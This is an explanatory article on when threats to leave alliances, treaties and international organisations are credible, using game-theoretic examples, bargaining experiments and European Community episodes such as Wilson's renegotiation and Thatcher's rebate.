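# When is a threat to leave a coalition believed? Conditional exit threats in alliances, treaties and shared safety commitments

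## What is a conditional exit threat, and when is it credible?

In the spring of 1953, while the United States was negotiating the Korean War armistice, President Syngman Rhee of South Korea threatened to take his army out of the United Nations command and fight on alone unless the United States gave his country a mutual defence treaty. The two governments signed the treaty that October.

A conditional exit threat is a party's statement that it will leave a joint arrangement, such as an alliance, a treaty, an international organisation or a looser pact, unless the others meet a stated demand. The demand of most interest here is for a guarantee, a binding promise that the others cannot easily take back, such as a defence treaty. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) suggested that a strong state's treaty with a weak one is best seen as "a device for surrendering an embarrassing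 freedom of choice". Without a treaty, the strong state can decide on the day of an invasion that the weak one isn't worth a war. Signing makes that decision much harder, which is why the weak state wants the treaty.

Leaving a coalition usually hurts the party that leaves as well as those that stay, so they have reason to doubt a threat to leave. Much of the theory is about when that doubt is justified.

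### Warnings, vetoes, promises and defection

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats from warnings. A threat, in his sense, is an announcement that one will respond to some contingency by doing what one "would manifestly prefer not to do". Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, since you would be glad to call them, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat. By this standard, a state that says it will leave an alliance unless its demands are met is giving a warning if it has a better alliance to join, and making a threat if it has nowhere to go. Ordinary usage calls both statements threats, and this wider sense is more useful for exits because the partners often can't tell which of the two they are hearing. An announcement of departure with no demand attached is not a threat even in this wider sense.

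A member with a veto can stop the others from acting while remaining a member, whereas a member that leaves gives up its say, and the others may carry on without it. Rhee could walk away from the armistice but could not veto it.

*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a commentary on Schelling's book, points out that nobody has to carry out a successful threat, but whoever makes a successful promise has to keep it. A conditional exit threat involves promises on both sides. The threatener demands one promise, the guarantee, and at least implicitly makes another, the assurance, that it will stay and stop threatening once it has what it asked for.

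Defection means breaking an arrangement's obligations while formally remaining in it. A state that quietly exceeds a treaty's limits has defected but not left. Writing in Good Authority, the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2026) define withdrawal from an international organisation as a member's removing itself from all its contractual obligations and legally ending its membership. In a suspension, by contrast, the other members suspend a state that has violated a rule. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also treat exit as a process, which can run from a threat through a formal announcement and a waiting period to the day the departure takes effect. A conditional exit threat usually comes at the start of that process, when all parties can still change course.

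The vocabulary of exit comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a citizen emigrates, or they can use voice, which means complaining and pressing for change from within. Loyalty, for Hirschman, was an attachment that makes people more willing to speak up before they leave. He thought that the possibility of exit gives complaints their force, but also that easy exit can reduce complaints, because the people most likely to make them have already left. In his terms, a conditional exit threat is a use of voice backed by the possibility of exit.

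### What the threatener would do after a refusal

A threat to leave is credible, in the game-theoretic sense, when the others believe it because the threatener would prefer to leave once its demand is refused. Game theorists test this by reasoning backward from the refusal. At that point the threat has failed in its purpose, and the threatener must choose between leaving and staying. The partner can work out which the threatener would prefer, and answers the demand accordingly. The threatener can foresee that answer and decide whether the threat is worth making at all. A set of plans is called subgame perfect if nobody would prefer to depart from their plan at any point where they have to choose, a "subgame" being whatever remains of the game from that point on. Reinhard Selten proposed the idea in 1965.

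In an invented example, a threatener belongs to an arrangement with one partner. Staying is worth 4 to the threatener without the guarantee and 6 with it. Leaving for good, its outside option, is worth 3. The partner loses 10 if the threatener leaves and loses 2 by giving the guarantee.

| Outcome | Threatener | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener stays, no guarantee | 4 | 0 |
| Threatener stays, with the guarantee | 6 | −2 |
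| Threatener leaves | 3 | −10 |

If the partner doesn't know whether the threatener would leave after a refusal, it has to estimate the chance of departure, *p*. It loses 10 × *p* on average by refusing and 2 for certain by conceding, so it should concede whenever it thinks *p* is above 20%. This threshold is low, since a partner can think the threatener is four times as likely to stay as to leave and still be on the edge of conceding.

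Yet the threat is not credible, because after a refusal the threatener would get 3 by leaving and 4 by staying, so it would stay. A partner that knows these payoffs sets *p* at zero and refuses, and the threatener still gets the 4 it had before making the threat.

If the threatener plans to leave when refused, and the partner plans to concede to avoid the loss of 10, their plans form a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory. Neither gains by changing its own plan alone. By refusing, the partner would lose 10 instead of 2, and the threatener already has its best outcome. But the equilibrium is stable only because the partner never refuses. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria of this kind, because the threatener would not actually leave if the partner refused.

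The example also shows that a threat's credibility depends on whether the threatener would do better by carrying it out than by backing down, not on which side would be hurt more. If the threatener left, the partner would lose 10 and the threatener only 1, but the threat is still not credible. Schelling argued this point against R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, two game theorists who had summed up threats in the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". He wrote that if I threaten to blow us both up unless you close the window, you know that I won't, unless I have somehow left myself no choice. A threatener can sometimes change its own payoffs in advance by binding itself. Schelling did give relative damage a smaller role. If the other side might ignore even a firm threat by mistake, a party with a lot to lose from carrying it out may decide not to make it.

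### When the partner cannot see the outside option

The 20% matters because partners seldom know the threatener's payoffs exactly. Suppose there are two kinds of threatener. A resolute party would leave if refused, because its outside option is worth, say, 5. A bluffer would stay, because its outside option is worth only 3. Either can make the same threat with little loss to itself, so the partner can't use the threat alone to tell them apart and must rely on its prior belief about how likely each kind is.

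Suppose the partner believes that a quarter of the parties in this position are resolute. It then expects to lose 2.5 on average by refusing and 2 by conceding, so it concedes, and the bluffers get a guarantee that a better-informed partner would have denied them. If it believes the share is 15%, it expects to lose only 1.5 by refusing, so it refuses. The bluffers stay and get 4. The resolute parties leave, and each time one does, the partner loses 10 when it could have lost 2 by conceding. Refusing was reasonable given what the partner knew, though it will look like a mistake afterwards.

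Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, reached the same result in a formal version of Hirschman's scheme. In their game, a government has taken some benefit from a citizen, who can leave, protest, or put up with it, which they call loyalty. If she protests, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her, and if it ignores her she chooses again between leaving and staying. When the government cannot tell whether she would really leave, there is an equilibrium in which citizens protest whether or not they would, and the government gives way if it thinks the probability of a real departure is above 1/*L*. Here *L* is the value of keeping the citizen, with the value of the benefit set at 1. In this section's example, keeping the threatener is worth five times what it takes to provide the guarantee, so the threshold is again 1/5, or 20%.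 They advise citizens who have no real exit to avoid any action that might reveal this.

Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds "when the chips were down". A government that would stay once refused counts as bluffing in this calculation, even if it fully intended to leave when it made the threat.

### Three questions for any exit threat

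A conditional exit threat has to meet three conditions: the party would leave if refused, its leaving would hurt the others more than providing the guarantee would, and it would stay if satisfied.

In the example, the first answer is no, because 3 is less than 4. If the outside option were 5, the answer would be yes and the threat would pass all three tests. The threatener would leave if refused (5 is more than 4), the partner would rather give up 2 than lose 10, and the threatener would stay once it had the guarantee (6 is more than 5).

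People tend to forget the second question when they treat a good exit option as power in itself. Clark and colleagues call a government "dependent" if it values keeping the citizen more than the benefit it took, and "autonomous" otherwise. An autonomous government ignores every protest, even from citizens who will certainly leave. In their reading, Hirschman assumed dependence without saying so, since a firm that loses customers loses revenue. That assumption often fails outside the market, and some alliances and treaties have members the rest could do without.

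The loss from conceding, in the second question, can also be larger than it looks. If granting one member's demand obliges the partner to grant the same to everybody, the partner has to count the losses from all the guarantees together. If each guarantee means a loss of 2 and four other members are ready to claim one, the first concession leads to a total loss of 10. That is as much as the partner would lose from the departure, so it gains nothing by giving in to a single member's threat. Schelling noted that bargainers universally plead that a favour to one would have to become a favour to all, and sometimes this is true.

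Two things can go wrong on the third question. The outside option may be so good that no guarantee would keep the party in. If that option is worth 7, the party would leave with or without a guarantee, so the partner would gain nothing by offering one. A slightly less attractive option can have a similar effect if making the demand reduces the party's payoff. Suppose that campaigning for the guarantee reduces it by 0.5, so that success is worth 5.5. With an outside option of 5.8, the party would leave without making a demand, although it would have stayed had the partner offered the guarantee unasked. Clark and colleagues describe a game with this feature and use it to explain why rich people under repressive governments often leave without protest.

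The other problem is that the threatener may take the guarantee and then leave anyway, or come back with a new demand. Clark and colleagues' game leaves out this possibility because it ends when the government gives way, but a small game of Schelling's includes it. One player is under threat from another. The threatened player gets 5 if there is no effective threat, and 1 if it defies the threat and the other player carries it out. If it complies, it gets 4 if the threatener then behaves well and 0 if the threatener takes advantage. Without a promise of good behaviour, complying is worth 0 and defying is worth 1, so the player defies even a threat that it fully believes. A partner in the running example faces the same risk, because if it gives the guarantee and the threatener still leaves, it ends at −12, worse than if it had refused and been left. A threat of exit therefore needs an assurance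 that the threatener will stay and demand nothing more if it gets the guarantee, and a threatener that sounds too eager to go can make its partner less willing to comply.

Counting how often spoken threats succeed will probably understate how much the possibility of exit is worth, because the most credible threats often don't need to be spoken. Clark and colleagues extend their game by one earlier move, in which the government decides whether to take the benefit. A government that depends on the citizen and knows she would leave never takes it, so she gets her way without saying anything. Similarly, partners who need a member and can see that it would leave will often give the guarantee before anyone demands it. Publicly reported threats therefore come disproportionately from cases where someone was bluffing or had misjudged the other side.

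## Does having somewhere else to go give a party bargaining power?

In the running example, the partner could only grant the guarantee or refuse it. But many real demands vary in size. An ally can ask for more or fewer troops, and a treaty member can ask for a larger or smaller rebate. The parties then have to settle how much the threatener gets. In the standard theory of bargaining, a party with a better alternative often gets nothing extra, even though it seems obvious that it should get more.

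### How two parties divide a surplus

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982. Two parties can share a surplus of 10 once they agree on a division, and get nothing until then. One of them proposes a division. If the other refuses, some time passes and it makes the next proposal, and they alternate until one accepts. Neither can leave, so the only pressure to agree is that each would rather have its share sooner. Suppose each values 10 in the next round as much as 9 now.

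Let *x* be the proposer's share. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and gets *x* a round later, which is worth 0.9*x* today. It therefore accepts 0.9*x* and refuses anything less, so the proposer offers exactly that. The two shares add up to 10, so *x* + 0.9*x* = 10, and *x* is about 5.26. The responder gets the other 4.74, and they agree in the first round. Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame perfect outcome.

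The proposer does slightly better because the responder would have to wait to make its own offer. This advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter, until both get almost exactly 5. A difference in patience matters more. If the proposer valued 10 in the next round at 9.5 today, and the responder still valued it at 9, the proposer would get about 6.9.

### Two predictions about the outside option

Now suppose that one party, the member, can leave and get *w* elsewhere, while its partner has no alternative. One common prediction, informally called "split the difference", is that the member gets *w* and the two parties split the rest equally, which gives the member *w* + (10 − *w*)/2 in total. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash derived from a set of axioms in 1950, with the outside option as the "disagreement point".

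The rival prediction, the outside option principle, is that the member gets its ordinary share of 5 unless *w* is more than 5, in which case it gets *w*.

| Outside option *w* | Member's share if they split the difference | Member's share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 |

The principle follows from the same backward reasoning that showed the threat in the running example was empty. When *w* is 3 and the partner offers 5, the member would lose by leaving, and the partner knows it. When *w* is 6, an offer of 5 won't keep the member, so the partner raises it to 6. The member might still demand 8 and threaten to leave, but once offered 6 it gains nothing by leaving, so the partner can safely refuse. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, explains that a threat to leave stops being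 credible as soon as the other side is willing to match the outside option.

If the principle is right, a state that builds up an alternative to its alliance may gain nothing from it for a long time. Raising *w* from 0 to 5 gains it nothing, but each unit above 5 gains it a full unit, twice as much as it would gain if the parties split the difference.

The argument depends on an assumption about timing. A party can leave only after it rejects an offer, not right after the other side rejects one of its own offers. The partner therefore always has time to make one more offer. Wickelgren borrows a comparison from the economist Avner Shaked: a trader haggling in person can shout a last price at a customer who is walking away, but a customer on the telephone can hang up and buy from someone else at once, which makes the customer's last proposal a final offer. Leaving an alliance or a treaty is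 more like haggling in person, since it usually takes months and the other members can make a new offer in that time.

Other assumptions also matter. In *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining*, chances to leave come up at random after a refusal, and outside options of middling value allow a range of outcomes, some with delay. Abreu and Manea (2026), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can choose between two buyers. If the buyers value the goods at 10 and 6, the principle predicts a price of 6. But without further assumptions about how the parties behave, subgame perfect outcomes include any price from 5 to 10. The price can fall below 6 because the seller would have to bargain with the second buyer too, and might get less than 6. A state that threatens to leave one alliance for another is in the same position, since its outside option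 is whatever terms the other alliance would give it.

### What people do in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference, using students at the London School of Economics who were new to bargaining theory. The outside option principle predicted their deals much better.

This is good evidence against splitting the difference, but weaker evidence that people reason as the principle requires. When *w* is 3, two people who think equal shares are fair will also settle on 5, and experiments on other kinds of bargaining suggest that many people do think so. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), Anbarci and Feltovich gave pairs of students £10 to divide. Each student first earned a fallback payment by putting strings of letters into code, and received it if the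 pair failed to agree. Nobody could walk out to a better deal, so standard theory predicted that the pairs would split the difference between their fallbacks. In most conditions, the students made less use of a good fallback than predicted, which Anbarci and Feltovich attribute largely to the appeal of an equal split. The students used their position about as fully as predicted only when they could exchange offers freely and one of them had a fallback of more than £5, which made equal shares worse for that person than no deal.

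Anbarci and Feltovich also describe a 1993 experiment by Kahn and Murnighan that did include outside options. The experiment varied the value of the option, whether a party could opt out on its own, and three other features of the game. Outcomes moved 48% to 88% as far as the theory predicted, depending on the measure.

So the best test of the principle is an outside option worth more than half the surplus. Equal shares are then no longer acceptable to both sides, and the two predictions still differ clearly, at 6 and 8 in the example. Wickelgren points out that a taste for fairness doesn't necessarily favour splitting the difference, because the outside option principle generally leads to more equal shares when both sides stand to gain. Research on informal agreements also gives the principle some support. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) adapted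 both predictions to people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. A version of the outside option principle called "deal-me-out" fitted their experimental results best.

### What a party gets while the dispute lasts

A party's payoff during a dispute can matter more than what it would get after leaving. In Wickelgren's example, a homeowner selling her house still enjoys living there while she negotiates, so she is in less of a hurry and can hold out for a better price. But she can take another buyer's money only by ending the negotiation. Economists call the benefit of living there an inside option and the other buyer's offer an outside option. Splitting the difference is the right prediction for inside options.

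Suppose the member would get 3 in total, spread over the whole dispute, if the dispute never ended. It then gets 6.5 of the surplus, whereas an outside option of 3 gained it nothing. Losses the partner would suffer during the dispute also raise the member's share. If the member gets nothing during the dispute but the partner would lose 2 in an endless deadlock, the member gets 6, which is half of 12 (the surplus of 10 plus the avoided loss of 2). A loss of 2 that the partner would suffer only after the member left would not raise the member's share, because the partner can prevent the departure by matching the member's outside option.

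Wickelgren uses a simplified version of an American lawsuit, *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal*, to show how far apart the answers can be. A mining company has promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land, which would cost the company $30,000 and is worth $8,000 to the farmer. If a court gives the farmer the right to insist on this, the company will want to pay to avoid it. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $19,000. But once the soil is back, the two sides have nothing left to bargain over, so restoration is an outside option for the farmer, and the company need not offer more than $8,000.

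He contrasts this with a contract to deliver coal every month. The seller loses 10 on each delivery and the buyer gains 2. If both sides discount the future by a tenth each month, the seller's total loss is 100 and the buyer's total gain is 20. The seller can go on delivering while they negotiate, so they split the difference and the seller pays 60 to end the contract. The seller could instead have broken the contract and paid damages of 80, but that option doesn't affect the price because paying 60 is already better.

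Members of an existing coalition usually keep their benefits while they argue, which is one reason their disputes can drag on. A member may gain more by making the deadlock unpleasant for the others than by finding somewhere better to go.

### How an alternative can hurt its owner

In the cases so far, an outside option has been useful or irrelevant, but it can do harm when the other side has private information. Suppose a buyer values a seller's goods at either 12 or 8, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller also knew, they would divide the gain equally and trade at 6 or 4.

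The seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the goods, so it asks for 6. A buyer who values them at 12 pays at once, while a buyer who values them at 8 holds out for a while and then pays 4. The delay convinces the seller that the buyer's value is 8, because a buyer with the higher value would not gain by waiting. The delay must be long enough to reduce the value of a deal by a quarter. The higher-value buyer's gain from waiting to pay 4 then falls from 12 − 4 = 8 to 6, which is no more than the 12 − 6 = 6 it gains by paying immediately.

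Now suppose that the seller can sell elsewhere for 3.5. This matters even though it is less than the lower price of 4. If delay uses up a quarter of the value, a price of 4 is worth only 3 to the seller, who would rather take the 3.5. The less keen buyer therefore has to come back sooner, before the delay has used up more than an eighth of the value. With this shorter delay, a keener buyer would gain 7 by pretending to be less keen and only 6 by paying at once, so the seller can no longer count on getting 6 from a keen buyer.

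The numbers are invented, but the argument comes from Wickelgren's *The Effect of Outside Options on Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, and he published the result in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (2009). The seller can't solve the problem by threatening to leave, because the buyer can always beat 3.5 with a last offer. Wickelgren concludes that makers of specialised products might gain by making them harder to sell elsewhere, even at some expense.

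In a coalition, a partner that says it can't give a generous guarantee plays the buyer's role. If the member can wait, a long refusal is some evidence that the partner is telling the truth. If everyone knows the member would soon leave instead, partners that could give the guarantee also have more reason to hold out.

### Leaving and blocking in the European Community

Members of an international body can often block a change as well as leave. Slapin (2007), in *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration*, models how these two powers interact. He places two states on a line from 0 (no integration) to 1 (full integration). One, the "laggard", wants a little integration, and its partner wants much more. Suppose the laggard's ideal point is 0.2 and its partner's is 0.8, they start from 0, and each state's loss is the distance between its ideal point and the policy they adopt.

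If the laggard has a veto and nobody can leave, the partner proposes 0.4. It can't get more, because 0.4 and 0 are equally far from what the laggard wants.

If the laggard leaves, each state follows its own ideal policy but suffers a penalty, such as damage to its reputation. The laggard would lose 0.6 by accepting 0.8, so it prefers to leave if its penalty is less than 0.6. It would lose 0.2 by accepting 0.4, so it stays for the compromise if its penalty is more than 0.2. A threat to leave can therefore win the compromise only if the laggard's penalty is between 0.2 and 0.6. The partner's penalty must also be more than 0.4, because the partner would lose 0.4 by compromising.

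When the laggard's penalty is above 0.6, the possibility of exit hurts the laggard. The partner insists on 0.8 and the laggard accepts, although it loses three times as much as it would have with a veto or with no integration at all. A veto would have let the laggard keep things as they were, but when exit is possible, the partner can tell it to accept the change or leave.

Slapin's main examples are two British prime ministers. Harold Wilson threatened to leave the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, in 1974. Margaret Thatcher held up EC business until the other members agreed in 1984 to reduce Britain's payments through a 66% rebate. They could have gone ahead without Britain in a "two-speed Europe", an idea then under discussion. Slapin suggests that they gave way because they expected to want vetoes of their own, West Germany over monetary union and France over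 farm subsidies. This is plausible, but he infers it from the two countries' interests, not from anything their leaders said.

His model also assumes that both sides know all the penalties. In the same paper, he judged it highly unlikely that any member at the time could credibly threaten to leave the EU altogether, but Britain voted to leave nine years later. If outside observers can misjudge a state's willingness to leave, its partners probably can too.

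Schneider and Cederman (1994), in *The change of tide in political cooperation*, build their model of European integration on this uncertainty. One state, the laggard, wants a modest treaty and its partner wants an ambitious one, but both prefer either treaty to the laggard leaving. However, if the laggard has promised its voters the modest treaty, it suffers a penalty for giving in. The partner doesn't know whether the laggard is resolute and would leave to avoid this penalty, or is bluffing and would give in rather than leave.

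If the partner knew whether the laggard was resolute, there would be no bluffs and no departures. A resolute laggard would get the modest treaty, and a bluffer would accept the ambitious one. Without that knowledge, the partner gives in whenever it thinks the chance of facing a resolute laggard is above a threshold. As in the running example, the threshold depends on the partner's two possible losses. Below it, bluffers make the demand only some of the time and the partner sometimes refuses, so a resolute laggard may leave even though a treaty would have been better for everyone.

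Schneider and Cederman open with Wilson's renegotiation of Britain's EC membership. Britain had joined in January 1973. Labour's manifesto for the February 1974 election promised new terms and warned that if the talks failed, "we shall not regard the Treaty obligations as binding upon us". Helmut Schmidt, then the West German chancellor, wrote in his memoirs that he saw a "possible threat with a British exit". Schneider and Cederman say he was unsure whether to believe the threat, and he conceded. He later described the settlement as "by no means cheap for Germany". Wilson announced that he had won significant concessions and recommended staying in, and voters agreed in a June 1975 referendum.

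The case fits the model, but a memoir can't show what Schmidt would have done if he had known Wilson would stay. The concessions also didn't satisfy Britain for long. By 1979, Thatcher regarded its payments to the EC as an injustice left over from the 1975 settlement.

The model also predicts that a threat works less well when the partners can manage without the laggard. Schneider and Cederman's example is the European Monetary System in 1978, a scheme for stabilising exchange rates. Britain opposed it, but its prime minister, James Callaghan, recalled having little doubt that "France and Germany would go ahead even if Britain did not join". They did, and Britain stayed out of the exchange rate mechanism.

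Schneider and Cederman list eight disputes between 1963 and 1992. In the four where they see a threat to leave the EC altogether, the threatening state got the modest outcome it wanted. In the two where Britain threatened only to stay out of a particular project, the other states got the ambitious outcome they wanted. The pattern is suggestive, but they chose the disputes as illustrations and did not test their model statistically.

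Their classification is also debatable. They count Thatcher's campaign for a rebate as a threat of full exit, while Slapin says she never threatened to leave. Two of the other successes were those of the French president, Charles de Gaulle, who kept Britain out of the EC in the 1960s and, from July to December 1965, withdrew France from the EC's decision-making between governments while it remained a member. These three campaigns arguably worked by making the deadlock painful for the other members. If so, Wilson's was the only one of the four that rested mainly on a threat to leave.

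### When cooperation weakens the outside option

These models treat a state's outside option as fixed before bargaining starts, but joining an arrangement can change it. A country that closes its less competitive factories after a trade agreement will find it harder to leave the agreement, and its partner may later use this to demand better terms. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, asks what happens when states foresee this danger but can't tell how badly it affects each of them.

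Suppose two states can gain 6 between them from shallow cooperation, which they can reverse fairly easily, or 10 from deep cooperation, which they can't. If deep cooperation later broke down, the state that had adapted easily would be left with −1 and the more vulnerable state with −13. Urpelainen assumes that, once the states have adapted, they bargain again and split equally what they gain by avoiding a breakdown. Together they would get 10 instead of −14, a gain of 24, so each gets 12 more than a breakdown would leave it. The less vulnerable state ends with 11 and the vulnerable one with −1. Shallow cooperation would have given them 3 each, so the vulnerable state refuses deep cooperation.

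If both states knew which was vulnerable, the less vulnerable one could pay the other 5 in advance, and they would end with 6 and 4, both better than 3. But a state that is not vulnerable has reason to say that it is. The false claim brings it compensation if the other state is not vulnerable either, and saves it from paying if the other state is vulnerable. States therefore can't tell from talk alone which of them need compensation, and a deal that would benefit both may fail. When states that differ in vulnerability do cooperate, the more vulnerable one sometimes pays the other.

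States can thus have reason to overstate or understate their outside options. A member threatening to leave wants the others to think it would do well outside, while a state negotiating its entry may want the members to think it would be ruined if the talks failed.

Urpelainen illustrates the problem with a plan for a European fighter aircraft in the mid-1980s. France would not give West Germany an equal share without a substantial payment, partly because it feared that West German firms would learn to build fighters and then compete with French firms for exports. Before the 1988 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States, Canadian opponents warned that once Canada's industries had adapted, the United States could win concessions by threatening to end the agreement.

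The result depends heavily on the assumption that the states split the difference. Under the outside option principle, a fallback of −13 would not harm the vulnerable state, because the other state could not credibly threaten to leave and the two would share the 10 equally. Urpelainen's assumption makes more sense if the losses begin during the dispute, as they would if a larger neighbour closed its market and offered to reopen it on better terms. The smaller country would then lose exports every month it held out.

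One remedy he considers is for vulnerable states to prove their weakness by doing something that a less vulnerable state would find too burdensome. He doubts that many such actions exist, because less vulnerable states are generally better at adjusting their policies. Another is to hand the relevant decisions to an international organisation, so that no member can reopen the bargain. This works only where states can delegate the policy completely, which they have not done in trade. The World Trade Organization can rule on disputes, but it can't change a member's tariffs itself.

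## How can a party commit itself to a departure that would hurt it?

In the running example, the threat to leave was empty because staying after a refusal was worth 4 and leaving only 3. A party in this position can look for a better outside option or make staying worse. Suppose it arranges to incur a penalty if it threatens to leave, is refused and stays anyway. If the penalty is more than 1, staying after a refusal is worth less than 3, so the party would leave. A partner that knows this concedes, and the party gets 6 without incurring the penalty.

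Schelling built his 1956 essay on the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". One of his examples is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so announcing a limit of $16,000 does little good. But suppose the man makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

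The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, leaving the third party with no winnings. The devices available to governments and organisations tend to have similar weaknesses.

### Pledges, mandates, agents and reputations

The simplest device is a public pledge. A leader who tells voters that the country will leave an alliance unless it gets a defence treaty will look weak if the country stays without one. Schelling noticed that governments entering negotiations often seem to stir up opinion at home so that they can't make concessions. For this to work, the public has to know both what the leader demanded and what the leader got. A demand for a ratified treaty commits the leader more firmly than a demand for "adequate assurances",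 which the leader could claim to have won after almost any outcome. The partner can also offer the leader an excuse for staying, for instance by adding new subjects to the talks so that the result is hard to compare with the original demand. A partner that foresees such an excuse has less reason to believe the threat.

A government can also ask its legislature to fix its position. Schelling observed that when American negotiators work under a law that Congress won't have time to change, their foreign counterparts can see that they have no room to give way. A government with a secure majority gains less from this, because it could change the law whenever it liked. A referendum is harder to reverse, but it may bring about the departure that the government only wanted to threaten. As British prime minister, David Cameron promised a vote on EU membership, agreed new terms with the other members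 in February 2016 and campaigned to stay, but he lost the vote that June.

A party can also hand the decision to somebody else. A motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it needs to protect its reputation for the next claim. Similarly, a government could send a negotiator who openly wants to leave, or give its negotiator instructions that the government can't change before the talks end. The partner's obvious response is to appeal directly to the government. If the government can't overrule its negotiator, it may lose a deal it would have been glad to accept.

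A party can also stake its reputation in other disputes. A union that deals with many factories can claim that giving way at one would weaken it at the rest, which a company with a single factory cannot. Someone who bargains repeatedly with the same partner can argue that a retreat now would invite tougher treatment next time. This second argument suits exit threats badly, because a party that leaves for good will have fewer dealings with the partners it left. For reputation to commit it to leaving, it has to care about how others elsewhere see it.

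Some evidence suggests that reputation helps. In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) studied 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions between 1945 and 2005. They scored each state that made a threat from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) on how firmly it had stuck to its earlier sanctions. Among threats that never led to sanctions, each extra point roughly doubled the odds that the target gave way or settled. States with a firm record may also be more powerful, but the analysis controls for the target's expected losses and for whether the United States made the threat.

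### Tying hands and sinking costs

International relations scholars usually call the penalty that voters or other observers impose on a leader for backing down an "audience cost". Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two governments. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who expect to back down prefer to do so early, so each government learns something about the other from its willingness to continue.

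In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes this kind of signal, which he calls tying hands, from sinking costs. A leader who ties hands creates a penalty that applies only if they fail to follow through. A leader who sinks costs spends something at the start, for instance by mobilising troops, and can't recover it whatever happens. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff by sending either signal and then giving way when challenged.

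Sinking costs is a poor way to back up a threat to leave, at least in the running example. Suppose a resolute party, for which leaving is worth 5, spends money to prove it is serious. The guarantee would raise its payoff from 5 to 6, so it would spend at most 1. A bluffer's payoff would rise from 4 to 6, so it would spend up to 2 and could match anything the resolute party spent. Fearon's signals are about how much a state cares about the issue, and a state that cares more will spend more. But a party with a better alternative needs the guarantee less. Tying hands avoids this problem because a resolute party doesn't intend to back down and so expects no penalty.

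Preparing to leave combines the two kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that a state pays for mobilising its army whatever happens, but that mobilising also makes it more likely to win a war. An alliance member might do something similar by building air defences to replace those of its allies. Suppose staying is worth 4 to the member, and building the defences uses up 0.5 but raises the value of leaving from 3 to 4.5. If its partner then refuses its demand, the member would get 4 by leaving (4.5 − 0.5) and 3.5 by staying (4 − 0.5), so it would leave. If the partner concedes, the member ends up with 5.5, more than the 4 it started with.

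In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, states sometimes bluff. The member could bluff here too if its new defences were worth less than they looked. If they raised the value of leaving only to 3.5, the member would still stay after a refusal, and the partner might not know that. If the preparations raised the value of leaving above 6, the member would leave even with the guarantee, so the partner would have no reason to offer one. Formal notice of withdrawal is a similar preparation, though a weaker one if the member can take it back.

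### Threatening a risk of departure

A party that can't credibly threaten to leave may be able to threaten something smaller. In his essay, Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into steps. An aid donor that wouldn't dare end all its aid can cut a little each time the recipient misuses some. A landlord can more easily shut off a tenant's utilities than evict the tenant. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he added threats that leave something to chance, in which the threatener starts a process it doesn't fully control.

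Suppose the threatener in the running example threatens to boycott the coalition's meetings if its partner refuses, and everybody thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the quarrel will then end in the threatener's departure. The partner would lose 2.5 on average from the boycott (a quarter of 10), so it would rather concede and lose 2. The threatener would lose only 0.25 on average (a quarter of 1), so its threat is credible if it would lose just over 0.25 by backing down. A threat of certain departure required a loss of more than 1.

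The risk has to be above the partner's 20% threshold, and it has to be real. If the threatener can call off the boycott whenever it becomes dangerous, the partner will expect it to do so. If the partner refuses by mistake, both sides face a one-in-four chance of a break that neither wanted.

### When bluffing pays

Bluffers still back down when the backing-down cost is below 1, but the cost gives them a reason to hesitate before making the threat. Suppose one party in ten is resolute, the rest are bluffers, and the backing-down cost is 0.5.

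If every bluffer made the threat, only 10% of threats would be genuine, which is below the partner's threshold. The partner would refuse them all, and bluffers would do better to stay quiet. If no bluffer made the threat, every threat would be genuine and the partner would always concede, so a bluffer would gain by threatening. In equilibrium, bluffers make the threat 4/9 of the time and the partner concedes to 20% of threats.

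To see why, suppose there are 1,000 parties, of which 100 are resolute and 900 are bluffers. All the resolute parties make the threat, and so do 400 of the bluffers. Of these 500 threats, 20% are genuine, so the partner does equally well by conceding or refusing. A bluffer that makes the threat has a 20% chance of 6 and an 80% chance of 3.5, for an average of 4, the same as it would get by keeping quiet. A resolute party averages 5.2 by making the threat and would get 5 by simply leaving.

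| Outcome | Resolute parties | Bluffers | Share of threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner grants the guarantee | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Threatener backs down | 0 | 320 | 64% |
| Threatener leaves | 80 | 0 | 16% |

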